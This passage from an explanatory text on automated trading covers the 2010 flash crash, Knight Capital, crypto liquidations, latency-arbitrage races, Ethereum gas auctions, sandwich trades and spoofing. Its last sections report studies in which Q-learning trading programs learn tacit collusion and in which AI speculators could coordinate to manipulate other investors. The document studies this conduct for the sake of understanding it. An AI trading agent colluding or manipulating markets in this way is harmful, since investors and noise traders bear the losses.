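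An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore end a typical day up to 500 contracts long or short, but during the day its position could usually differ from that final one by only about 50. The team labelled the 16 intermediaries with the most trades "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". These labels depended only on the earlier days, so an account kept its label however it behaved in the crash. Other researchers later supported the sorting with records of order messages and a simulated market.

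Those few accounts made about 34% of all trading volume on the earlier days and about 29% on 6 May. Yet their combined net inventory never exceeded about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the Market Makers' never exceeded 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts for long.

The team then asked whether either group had changed its behaviour during the fall. For every second of trading they estimated this equation:

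Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ βᵢ·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20.

Here y is the group's inventory, Δ means a change from one second to the next, p is the price in ticks, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₀ measures how many contracts the group tends to buy in the same second as a one-tick rise. Outside the crash it was about 31 for High Frequency Traders, who bought as prices rose and sold as they fell. For Market Makers it was about −15, so they traded against price movements, which is the textbook behaviour for market makers.

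During the fall in prices, only one of the High Frequency Traders' 21 price coefficients changed by a statistically significant amount, and the changes were not jointly significant. For Market Makers, β₀, the coefficient on the price change in the same second, went from about −15 to about −1. They almost stopped buying in the seconds when prices dropped, and bought a little later instead.

This supports the claim that the fastest traders did not suddenly panic, but it does not show that their behaviour stayed the same. The fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the estimates for it are imprecise. The High Frequency Traders' β₀ could have changed by about 40% in either direction without the test detecting it. The equation also explains only about 2% of the second-by-second variation in inventories. Once prices began to recover, the same coefficient became negative, so the traders' behaviour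 did change in the second half of the event.

### Four explanations and their evidence

Five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded. A large block of sell orders suggests that many people want to sell, so programs that read the order book lower their prices. The spoofer buys at the lower price and then cancels the block. Spoofing is an example of exploiting another system's rule, as described earlier.

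The main explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or missing |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's sell program | Long-term sellers outsold long-term buyers by 33,944 contracts during the fall, close to the 35,000 the program sold | An earlier sale of similar size by the same fund took over five hours for its first 75,000 contracts and caused no crash |
| Sarao's spoofing | He allegedly kept up to $200 million of false sell orders in the book for over two hours, at least a fifth of all sell orders waiting there | He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used the method on other days |
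| Fragmented markets | Shares kept falling after the futures recovered, and trading that normally ties the two together may have failed | It does not account for the original selling |
| Fast traders as amplifiers | They sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the halt, as prices dropped further | They held small positions throughout, and nobody has shown that their usual pattern changed during the fall |

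The case for blaming the sell program depends heavily on how it sold, and Kirilenko and colleagues report a disagreement about this. Nanex, a market data firm, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade immediately against waiting buyers. If so, its orders traded only when buyers accepted its prices, and it is harder to blame the fund for driving the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, studied the fund's own trades and found that half its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which trade immediately. That finding contradicts Nanex's claim but doesn't establish whether a slower program would have been harmless that afternoon.

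Menkveld and Yueshen's own explanation concerns *arbitrage*, which means buying something in one market and selling the same thing at a higher price in another. The SPY fund tracks the same index as the E-mini. When the E-mini falls below SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY or the underlying shares until the prices meet. This gives a large seller of E-minis access to buyers in every connected market. According to Menkveld and Yueshen, that link may have broken down during the crash. The seller would then have depended on the few buyers left in Chicago, and the price would have had to fall further to attract them. The link did work for part of the afternoon, since arbitrageurs transferred much of the selling to shares.

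Sarao's part is the hardest to judge. His false orders amounted to about 3,600 contracts at a time, a tenth of what the fund sold during the fall. They may still have mattered, because they stayed in the order book for so long and the programs reading it had no means of distinguishing them from real orders. I have found no comparison of the actual order book with what it would have looked like without them. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. His guilt on those charges did not depend on proof that he had caused the crash.

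Such a comparison would have to estimate how every program that read the book would have traded if his orders had not been there.

Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues described the role of high-frequency traders differently in successive versions of their account-level study. In an early version (2011), they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by their response to the selling. In the 2014 version, they wrote that the traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The published abstract reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. These statements are compatible, because a program can make a fall worse by trading as it does every day. On 6 May, high-frequency traders made about 26% of all sales that hit the best bid, but about 39% of the last hundred contracts sold before the bid dropped. They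 tended to sell at the better price just before it disappeared, which left slower sellers with worse prices.

The four explanations are compatible. In the best-supported account, a large sale under a carelessly designed rule entered a market already short of buyers, and fast resale and weakened links between markets then deepened the fall. The evidence doesn't support assigning each cause a percentage of the fall, because each one's effect depended on the others.

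### Knight Capital: one firm's malfunction

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and a setting in the new software switched it on. Knight had earlier moved the code that stopped this function once a customer's order was complete, so the function kept sending orders. It produced over four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 small customer orders. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

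Knight's malfunction moved prices and involved many firms' programs, so on a price chart alone it could look like a small flash crash. An investigator can distinguish a malfunction from an interaction by replaying one system against recorded market data, in which nobody reacts to it. If the failure recurs, that suggests a malfunction, and if it doesn't, that suggests an interaction. Knight's faulty server would still have sent orders endlessly, whereas the fund's 2010 program would have sold slowly for over two hours at an ordinary day's volume. Some events will involve both, and a replay can't show how much other traders added to the losses from a malfunction.

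### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges let customers bet on prices with borrowed money, against a deposit called *collateral*. If a bet loses too much, the exchange's *liquidation engine* closes it automatically. Closing a bet on a rising price means selling, which can lower the price enough to trigger further liquidations. If every 1% fall leads to forced sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, a 4% fall grows to 8%. If every 1% fall instead leads to forced sales that lower the price by another 1% or more, the fall continues until new buyers arrive or no vulnerable bets remain.

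On 10 October 2025, prices dropped sharply after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. CoinGlass, a data firm, counted over $19 billion in liquidated positions in 24 hours, held by about 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher because Binance, the largest exchange, did not report all its liquidations. The figure measures the size of the bets rather than the money lost. A customer who puts down $1,000 to make a $10,000 bet adds $10,000 to the count but may lose only the $1,000.

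Forced selling on one exchange can trigger forced selling on another, even when their liquidation engines are not directly connected. The selling lowers the price on the first exchange, arbitrageurs then push the price down on the second, and the engine there starts selling too. Some exchanges also use *auto-deleveraging*, which closes winning bets on the other side when a losing bet cannot be closed in the market. Hyperliquid, one of the exchanges hit hardest, did this that day. A trader who was long on one exchange and short on another could lose the winning half of a hedge and might then sell the other half to limit the risk.

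Some Binance customers had used USDe, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, as collateral for their bets. Its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at the price on its own market, so its engine closed bets that would have been safe at the outside price. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation to users affected by the fall in USDe and two other tokens. It also stated that the wider market had hit its low before these tokens lost their value, so they could not have started the crash. This is the same kind of timing test as the one for Procter & Gamble, though Binance has an interest in the result. The mechanism is clear, but how much of the fall it caused is not, because no regulator holds account-level records for all the exchanges like those the CFTC had for the E-mini.

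### Common errors

People look for a single culprit partly because courts and newspapers need someone to name. A mutual fund was blamed in 2010, then a man trading from his parents' house in 2015. An investigator can guard against this by asking whether the collapse would have happened without each suspect, and whether that suspect could have caused it in a calm market.

Kirilenko and colleagues had data only on completed trades. Sarao never meant his false orders to be executed, so the team could not have found the spoofing in those records, however carefully it sorted the accounts. A report should therefore list the kinds of behaviour that could not have appeared in its data, alongside the causes it rejects.

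Hindsight can bias how traders are classified. The team identified High Frequency Traders and Market Makers from trading before the crash, but it labelled "Fundamental Sellers" anew each day, according to whether they ended the day with a large short position. The group for 6 May therefore consists of accounts that had sold heavily by the end of the day, whatever they intended at 2:32. Hindsight also makes any unusual event before a collapse look like a warning. Researchers can guard against this by looking for days when the same thing happened and no collapse followed, such as the day of the fund's earlier sale or the other days on which Sarao was spoofing.

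## Measuring speed races between trading programs

Unlike the flash crash, which lasted about half an hour and made the news, speed races between trading programs end in millionths of a second, happen all day and involve only a few pounds each, so nobody can judge their total cost without counting them.

### How a stale price starts a race

Take a market maker that offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.995 each and to sell 1,000 at £10.005, when the shares are worth £10. A related price then jumps in Chicago, and every firm watching it can see that the shares are now worth £10.04. The offer to sell at £10.005 has become *stale*. What follows takes less time than a blink:

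1. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel the offer.
2. Other fast firms' programs send orders to buy at £10.005.
3. The exchange's computer handles the messages one at a time, roughly in order of arrival.
4. If the cancellation comes first, nobody trades. If an order to buy comes first, its sender gains 3.5p a share, or £35, and the market maker loses £35.

Traders call this *sniping*, and economists call it *latency arbitrage*, where latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it. The market maker and each rival send one message, so if six firms including the market maker are equally fast, its cancellation arrives first one time in six. A slight speed advantage would help a great deal, so each firm spends money on microwave links, cables and special hardware. Its rivals then do the same, and everyone's chances return to roughly what they were. *Evolution of Market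 Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

The market maker recovers its losses from everyone who trades with it. Let h be the *half-spread*, the gap between the shares' value and the price a customer gets. Let I be the number of ordinary trades in a day, J the number of public price jumps and m the size of each jump. A slow market maker that loses every race breaks even when

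I × h = J × (m − h), which gives h = J × m / (I + J).

With 70 ordinary trades and 10 jumps of 4p, h is 0.5p, as in the example. A pension fund that buys 1,000 shares therefore pays £5 towards races it took no part in. This is a simplified version of the condition that *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) takes from earlier theory. The full version adds the market maker's losses to traders with private information.

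### Why the losing orders matter

An ordinary record of the order book would show one trade at £10.005. It would omit the five messages that arrived too late, because they did not change the book, so a reader could not distinguish the race from any other purchase.

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the public data feed of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and finds orders reaching the exchange's computer within microseconds (millionths of a second) of one another. Its leading hypothesis is that these orders were part of races, but it can't confirm this because the feed omits failed attempts.

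Another approach is to look for stale prices instead of races. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) does this for 120 US shares from 2010 to 2023 by comparing the current midpoint between bid and ask with the previous best quotes. It counts an average of 68 opportunities per share per day, with a maximum of 1,211. The count doesn't measure how many firms pursued each opportunity, or whether any did.

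Aquilina and colleagues had data on the losers of speed races as well as the winners. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where O'Neill worked, used its legal powers to obtain every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest British companies. After the team dropped one day of corrupted data, the sample covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, which is the right place to time a race because a firm can't speed up a message after it gets there.

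### How to recognise a race

The team counted a set of messages as a race if it met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the book.
- At least one of them was trying to trade against the waiting offer. The others could be trying to trade or to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- They acted at the same time.

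The last condition is hard to apply because a precise enough clock will show any two messages arriving at different times. The team therefore asked whether the second sender could have been reacting to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. If the second message arrived less than about 179 microseconds after the first, its sender couldn't have known the first message's outcome, so both senders were presumably responding to the same earlier news. The team recalculated this limit for each race from the actual processing time and capped it at 500 microseconds.

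Messages arriving at random in a busy market would explain few of the 537 races a day that the method found. For a typical share among the 100 largest companies, two relevant messages would fall within 500 microseconds of each other by chance an estimated 3.6 times a day, or 13 times if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half hour.

Two trading desks at the same firm can count as competitors. A price jump large enough to set off contests at three price levels counts as three races, so the number of races can exceed the number of news events that started them.

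### What the London data showed

Shares in those 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged 70 a day, and a quarter of them had almost none. The most common gap between the first winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but a small random delay inside the exchange's system reversed the order.

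Together, the races in one large company's shares took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour trading day. About 22% of the day's trading volume occurred in that time.

Orders to trade won about 90% of races, and cancellations won the other 10%. Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for most of the losses. They did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the offers that snipers took. Two of the six did a lot of sniping and also posted many offers, while the other four took five times as much as they supplied.

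The slower firms tried to cancel their offers in under 8% of the races that involved them, compared with 35% for the top six firms. Aquilina and colleagues guess that a slow firm has already received notice of the trade by the time it works out that its price is stale. They could not check this without data from inside such a firm.

Offers that traded in races lost their owners an average of about 1.8 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent) of the value traded, while offers that traded at other times earned about 0.2 basis points. Both fast and slow firms showed this pattern, which supports the theory that market makers use profits from everyday trades to cover their losses in races.

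### The cost of a £1 million trade

An average race was worth just under £2. With about 71,000 races a day, that came to about £132,000 a day on this one exchange. This was 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or £42 per £1 million traded. As a share of trading outside races, which is closer to what an ordinary investor does, it was £53 per £1 million.

The average half-spread in the sample was about 3.2 basis points, so the same investor paid roughly £317 in all to trade £1 million immediately. The £53 is about 17% of that, and Aquilina and colleagues conclude that trading would be cheaper by that percentage in a market without latency arbitrage. This estimate comes from the break-even model, and nobody has tested it by removing the races and measuring the change in the spread. Investors would receive the saving only if competition forced market makers to pass it on.

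The study also reports that races make up about a third of the spread, which readers can easily mistake for the potential saving. In the example at the start, the shares' value moved 4p from the midpoint, but the sniper gained only 3.5p because it had to pay the half-spread. The one-third figure is based on the full price move, while the 17% saving is based on the sniper's gain.

These results depend on how a race is defined. Requiring three participants instead of two cuts the count for the largest companies from 537 a day to 229. Allowing up to three milliseconds between messages raises the share of volume in races from 22% to 44%, but some of the later messages may then be reactions to the earlier ones. The value of a race also depends on when the winner's new shares are priced. For the largest companies, it averages £0.40 after a millisecond, £1.72 after a second and £1.95 after ten seconds,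 the interval the team chose. After ten seconds, though, other news may also have moved the price. Even after one second, the winner has lost money in about a fifth of races.

The team estimated that races across the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year. The estimate ranged from $2.3 billion with a time window of 50 microseconds to $8.4 billion with a window of three milliseconds. Scaling the £42 on a £1 million trade in the same proportion gives about £20 to £70. The global total is the weakest number in the study because it extrapolates from nine weeks in London to markets with different rules and equipment. The London figures are also over ten years old, and the exchange and the firms have become faster since.

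At £53 per £1 million traded, a household moving £10,000 of savings would pay 53p. A fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay over half a million pounds without getting anything it wanted in return. Budish had argued since 2015 for *batch auctions*, which collect orders for a moment and match them together, so he had a public position on what the answer should be. Critics can repeat the method if they can get the messages.

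### Automation also made trading cheaper

The same firms' technology replaced human dealers who charged more. Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move to electronic markets clearly lowered trading costs overall, though most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before the speed race reached its present form.

The best-known evidence comes from *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011), by Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began publishing updated quotes automatically, starting with some shares and adding others in stages. This helped trading programs in some shares before others, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* repeats the finding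 in its account of the period.

This result compares automated trading with what came before it, while the London study compares automated trading with and without races, so the two don't conflict. If human dealers had charged £600 on the £1 million trade, automated trading could have saved the investor £283 and still cost £53 more than it would have without races. People who quote only one of these studies in an argument about high-frequency trading are usually addressing a different question from their opponent's.

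### Sudden price jumps that may not be races

Some researchers have suspected that fast programs not only add half a basis point to costs but also cause abrupt price jumps. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for jumps too quick for people to respond to. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when a price rose in the same way. They found 18,520 such events. The number rose sharply at durations below about a second, which they took as a sign of a change to trading among machines alone, with many programs using the same strategy at once.

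Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon proposed a more mundane explanation in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), while the Johnson team's work was circulating as a draft. They examined such events in the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and blamed market rules, in particular a type of order called an *intermarket sweep order*. American rules generally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere. The sender of a sweep order takes over that duty and must also send orders to the other exchanges' best quotes. The rules protect only the best quote at each exchange, not the offers behind it.

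A single seller can then produce a crash. Suppose one exchange has bids for 100 shares at $20.00 and for 100 more at every five-cent step below that. Another has bids for 100 at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A sweep order to sell 1,100 shares on the first exchange trades at eleven prices, ending at $19.50. The seller also has to fill the $20.00 bid on the second exchange but can ignore the bid for 5,000 at $19.99. The price on the first exchange has ticked down ten times and fallen 2.5% in an instant, which meets the Johnson team's definition of a crash even though no other program reacted.

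That seriously weakens the case for treating the 18,520 events as evidence of competing crowds. A count of price jumps can't distinguish one clumsy order from fifty programs selling together, for much the same reason that a list of trades can't reveal a race. Golub and colleagues didn't rule out a role for fast traders. They also linked the events to offers that appear and vanish quickly, and a thin order book lets one order move the price so far. But to show an interaction, a researcher needs to know who sent the orders, and price data don't include that information.

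### Gas auctions on Ethereum

On public blockchains, outsiders can watch the bidding itself. Ethereum is a blockchain that records payments and also runs programs. Some of these programs are *decentralised exchanges*, which carry out trades. Transactions wait in a public queue, the *mempool*, until someone adds a batch of them to the ledger as a *block*. In 2018, people called miners added a block about every 15 seconds.

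A transaction's *gas* measures how much computing it needs, and its sender offers a price per unit of gas. The fee is the gas used times that price. Miners normally put the transactions with the highest gas prices first, so a bot that wants to be first in the block has to outbid the others. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) calls these contests *priority gas auctions*.

One example began on 15 November 2018, when somebody offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. A bot could buy the token cheaply from one trader and sell it to this one in a single transaction, for a gain of 0.79 ether (the Ethereum network's currency), then worth $267. Two bots bid against each other on transaction fees to win the trade. The first opened at 25.10 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. The second bid 25.00 gwei 1.6 seconds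 later and almost immediately raised its bid to 28.75, and the first then bid 28.81. Five seconds into the auction, the bids had passed 130 gwei.

| | Winning bot | Losing bot |
|---|---|---|
| Price bid per unit of gas | 134.02 gwei | 133.76 gwei |
| Gas used | 113,265 | 33,547 |
| Fee paid | $5.13 | About $1.52 |
| Revenue | $267 | None |
| Result | Gain of about $262 | Loss of about $1.52 |

The paper also gives the winner's profit as $267, but that is the revenue before the fee. The losing transaction used less gas because the opportunity was already gone and it stopped early, without making the trade. It still took up space in the block and accounted for nearly a quarter of the gas used in this contest.

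After sending the bids that ended up in the block, the bots kept bidding for another eight seconds and sent 85 bids between them. The last bid was 8,856 gwei per unit of gas. If the bot that sent it had won at that price and used as much gas as the actual winner, it would have paid about one ether for a prize of 0.79 ether.

The public ledger contains only one of the many bids that each account made in a contest, so Daian and colleagues placed six modified computers around the network to record bids as they passed. They collected over 700 million observations in nine months. Their estimate of $6 million in total revenue from this simple kind of trade is a minimum, since they covered only certain exchanges and left out riskier strategies.

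The median winner kept about 65% of the prize, although competition might be expected to pass nearly all of it to the miners. Many opportunities attracted only one bot. Where several competed, Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots had learned to raise their bids in small steps, preserving the profit at the miners' expense. That would be close to tacit collusion, and their mathematical model has an equilibrium of this type. Profits alone don't prove it, because bots that were slow to respond would also leave money for the winner.

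The researchers also influenced the trading they were measuring. Most of the profitable bots arrived soon after the team published an early report on the opportunities in August 2017. The team later released a tool that reduced the gas bots had to pay for, and bots came to need it to compete. Researchers who publish live measurements of automated traders can expect the traders' operators to read them.

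### What the contests cost everyone else

*Maximal extractable value* (MEV) is the money someone can make by choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. *SoK* (2026), an MEV survey, says the gas auctions used up block space and raised fees for ordinary users, who had to compete with the bots for room.

Much of the bidding on Ethereum later moved to private auctions. According to *Time to Bribe* (2023), the company Flashbots runs sealed-bid auctions in which bots state what they will pay for a position and owe nothing if they lose. Failed bids no longer fill blocks, but they are also hidden from the public, so a researcher who counted failed transactions on the ledger would wrongly conclude that the bots had stopped competing.

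The waste continued on networks with lower fees. Flashbots reported in *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) that bots used more than half of the gas on leading networks in one family built on top of Ethereum, while paying less than a tenth of the fees. When an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, a bot can send hundreds that check for an opportunity and do nothing if there isn't one. Flashbots sells a remedy for this, so its figures should be checked independently. Even if they are somewhat high, extra capacity on such a network may go mostly to failed attempts.

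### Sandwich trades

The bots competing over the mistyped order were trying to exploit a mistake somebody had already made. In a *sandwich trade*, a bot buys just before an ordinary user's purchase, which makes the user's price worse, and sells just after.

This works best on exchanges that set prices by formula. A common formula keeps the product of a pool's two reserves constant. For example, a pool with no fees might hold 100 ether and 100,000 tokens when a user wants to spend 10 ether. If no other trade comes first, the user's payment raises the pool to 110 ether. The pool must then hold 90,909 tokens to keep the product constant, so the user receives 9,091.

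Now suppose a bot sees the order in the mempool and buys first, paying 5 ether for 4,762 tokens. The user's 10 ether then buys only 8,282 tokens. The bot sells its tokens back at the higher price for 5.97 ether, a gain of 0.97 ether before fees. The user has lost 809 tokens, about 9% of the purchase, and may never notice because the exchange applied its formula correctly.

Users can protect themselves by setting the minimum number of tokens they will accept. With a minimum of 9,000, the purchase in this example would have failed and the bot would have been left with unwanted tokens. The minimum caps the user's loss, but a bot that reads it in the waiting order can use it to work out how much to take. The bot can then make a smaller first trade that leaves the user with just over the minimum.

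The ledger preserves the order of the three transactions, which makes sandwiches much easier to identify afterwards than sniping in London. An investigator can calculate each ordinary user's loss by working out what that user would have received without the bot's first purchase. Aquilina and colleagues could put a value on each race, but they could only estimate the average cost passed on to ordinary investors.

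### When the bots were the prey

Sandwich bots follow a predictable rule, and in April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, used it against them. By then *validators*, who put up a deposit of ether, had replaced miners. Normally, a go-between called a *relay* hides a block's contents until the validator commits to the block by signing it.

The brothers ran their own validator. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, they placed eight bait transactions that looked like large purchases, timed for their validator's turn to propose a block. Bots prepared to sandwich these transactions. The brothers' validator then sent the relay a deliberately faulty signature, which the relay didn't check properly before releasing the block's contents. The brothers kept the bots' opening purchases and replaced the bait with large sales of the tokens the bots were buying. The bots paid inflated prices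 for tokens they could no longer sell, and the brothers made about $25 million in 12 seconds. The network fined their validator one ether, worth about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, among other counts. Hardly anyone disputed the facts. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* says the jury had to decide who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded. Prosecutors said the brothers had posed as an honest validator. The defence replied that a validator is code anybody can read, and that it can't pose as anything. The jury could not agree, and the trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict.

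On 16 November 2026 Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers in a decision that also provides for closing the case, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* (2026). Fraud required a false statement that mattered to the person who received it. She found that placing a transaction in the public queue was not a promise to the bots that tried to exploit it. The faulty signature was false, but the relay never checked the relevant fields, so those fields could not have affected the relay's actions. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use".

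The ruling is narrower than some people celebrating it suggested. Protos' *Code is Law* notes that Clarke considered only whether the evidence supported the charges, not whether the conduct was moral or broke some other law. A similar trick on a regulated stock exchange, whose members agree to follow its rules, could easily be judged differently. The bots' owners were also unusual victims, because they lost the money while trying to take it from somebody else.

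## Simulating markets of learning programs and language-model agents

Researchers can use simulations to study how a market would have behaved with different traders, which records of live markets don't show. They can run the same artificial market thousands of times and replace one program at a time. But it is hard to tell whether a result comes from the programs or from the design of the artificial market.

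### How Q-learning works

Many of these experiments use *Q-learning*, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much reward each action brings in each situation. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation, or *state*, and a column for every action. The number Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each action the program updates one cell:

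new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest number in that state's row. The *discount factor* ρ makes later rewards count for less. The *learning rate* α sets how much of the old estimate each new experience replaces, so some economists call it the forgetting rate.

Take the two booksellers from the earlier example, who each earn $500 a day when both charge $20. If they reprice once a day, either could earn $900 for one day by cutting to $19. With ρ at 0.9, charging $20 forever is worth 500 / (1 − 0.9), or 5,000. Suppose one program's estimate for the cut is 4,000 and α is 0.1. The program tries the cut at random and earns $900. The best number in its new row is only 3,000, because the rival usually responds with a cut of its own. The new estimate is

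0.9 × 4,000 + 0.1 × (900 + 0.9 × 3,000) = 3,960.

The price cut earned more that day than any other price could have, yet the program's estimate of the cut's value fell. In this way, a program can learn to keep its price high without instructions to do so or information about how its rival works.

The program normally takes the action with the highest number, but it sometimes picks at random, which is called *exploration*. Without exploration, it would never find out that a neglected action had become worthwhile. Experimenters usually make random choices rarer as training goes on. The mathematical guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment stays the same, but a rival that also learns breaks that assumption.

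### A market of informed traders

The economic experiments began with shop prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had Q-learning programs compete on price over many rounds. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues write in *Ex Machina* that the programs reliably learned to collude. Other researchers have since reported similar behaviour in auctions and securities markets.

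Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the experiment to a financial market, where traders can't see each other's orders. Each round of their simulation goes as follows:

1. The computer draws the asset's true value.
2. A few informed speculators learn that value and place orders.
3. *Noise traders* place random orders unrelated to the value.
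4. A large group of other investors buys more when the price is low and less when it is high, whatever the asset is worth.
5. A market maker sets one price for everyone, balancing the cost of holding inventory against the error in the price.

An informed speculator has to trade cautiously because its own order moves the price. Suppose a share trades at $100, two speculators know it is worth $110, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1.

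| | Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 each | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 each | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| Only one holds back | 2,500 and 3,750 | $106.25 | $9,375 and $14,063 |

The first row is the equilibrium, but both traders earn more if they both trade less. The price then closes only half of the gap to the true value, instead of two-thirds. Informed traders therefore collude by trading too little, which makes prices less accurate.

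In the simulations, Q-learning speculators earned more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or instruction to cooperate. Each program's state contained only the previous round's price and asset value. Prices became less informative and strayed further from true values, and the market became less liquid, so orders of a given size moved the price more. Dou and colleagues call the study a qualitative proof of concept, so it shows the direction of these changes but doesn't predict their size in any real market.

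### Punishment through prices

The speculators earned these profits in two ways, depending on the market. In a market with little noise trading and poor price accuracy, they learned a *price-trigger strategy*. Each speculator limits its trading as long as the price stays near the level expected when they all do. If the price moves far from that level, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits.

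In the table, a speculator that stops holding back while the others continue gains $1,563 once. Each round of ordinary competition afterwards costs it $1,389 compared with holding back, so two such rounds outweigh the gain if later rounds count nearly as much as the current one. The others can detect the deviation because the price reaches $106.25 instead of $105. But if noise traders often buy or sell 3,000 shares, their trades regularly move the price by $3, and the others can't detect a deviation that moves it by $1.25.

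Dou and colleagues prove that price-trigger collusion is impossible among fully rational traders when noise trading is heavy, or when other investors respond so strongly to price that it is already close to the true value. Traders who collude this way need prices that reveal each other's orders, but they also need their own orders to move the price only slightly, or their private information stops being profitable. Neither kind of market meets both conditions. The Q-learning programs learned price-trigger strategies only in markets where the proof doesn't rule out collusion.

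In the 2024 version of the paper, Dou and colleagues described a paradox in this result. Informative prices make it easier for the speculators to monitor each other, and the resulting collusion makes prices less informative.

### Collusion from biased learning

In the other markets the programs still earned more than competitive profits, for a reason that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose that both speculators in the example are holding back, and one tries the larger order of 3,750 shares. On average that order earns $14,063, and suppose that is also the program's current estimate. In one unlucky round noise traders also buy heavily and push the price up another $6. The program overpays by $2.25 a share and loses $8,438. Leaving later rounds aside, with α at 0.1 its estimate becomes

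0.9 × 14,063 + 0.1 × (−8,438) = 11,813.

After an unlucky round, the program's estimate of the profit from the larger order falls below the $12,500 from the smaller one, so it abandons the larger order and rarely tries it again. After an unusually lucky round, it keeps using the larger order, and later results bring the estimate back to its true average. The effects of bad luck therefore last longer than those of good luck, and they eliminate large orders first because their profits vary most. When every speculator learns this way, they all end up trading cautiously, which happens to benefit them as a group.

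| | Price-trigger strategy | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Little noise trading and inaccurate prices | Heavy noise trading or accurate prices |
| What keeps orders small | The threat of lower profits for all | Wrong estimates that nobody corrects |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore the asset's value | Noise traders |
| Less noise trading | Strengthens collusion | Weakens it |
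| Giving future profits more weight | Strengthens collusion | Makes little difference |

An investigator who suspected learned collusion could check how profits above the competitive level change when random trading dies down. A fall would suggest biased learning, and a rise would suggest price triggers.

It is open to dispute whether the price-trigger and biased-learning results both count as collusion. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of variants of the word and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Tacit collusion has never required an agreement, so the objection doesn't defeat the price-trigger result. It is stronger against biased learning, where no speculator deters another. A trader that worked out the true averages could place the larger order and earn $1,563 more. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium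 in the ordinary sense and should be easier to break, but the investors on the other side lose money until that happens.

### When speculators plan ahead

According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), later research by Goldstein and Dou, two members of the same team, shows how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate *positive-feedback investors*, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen.

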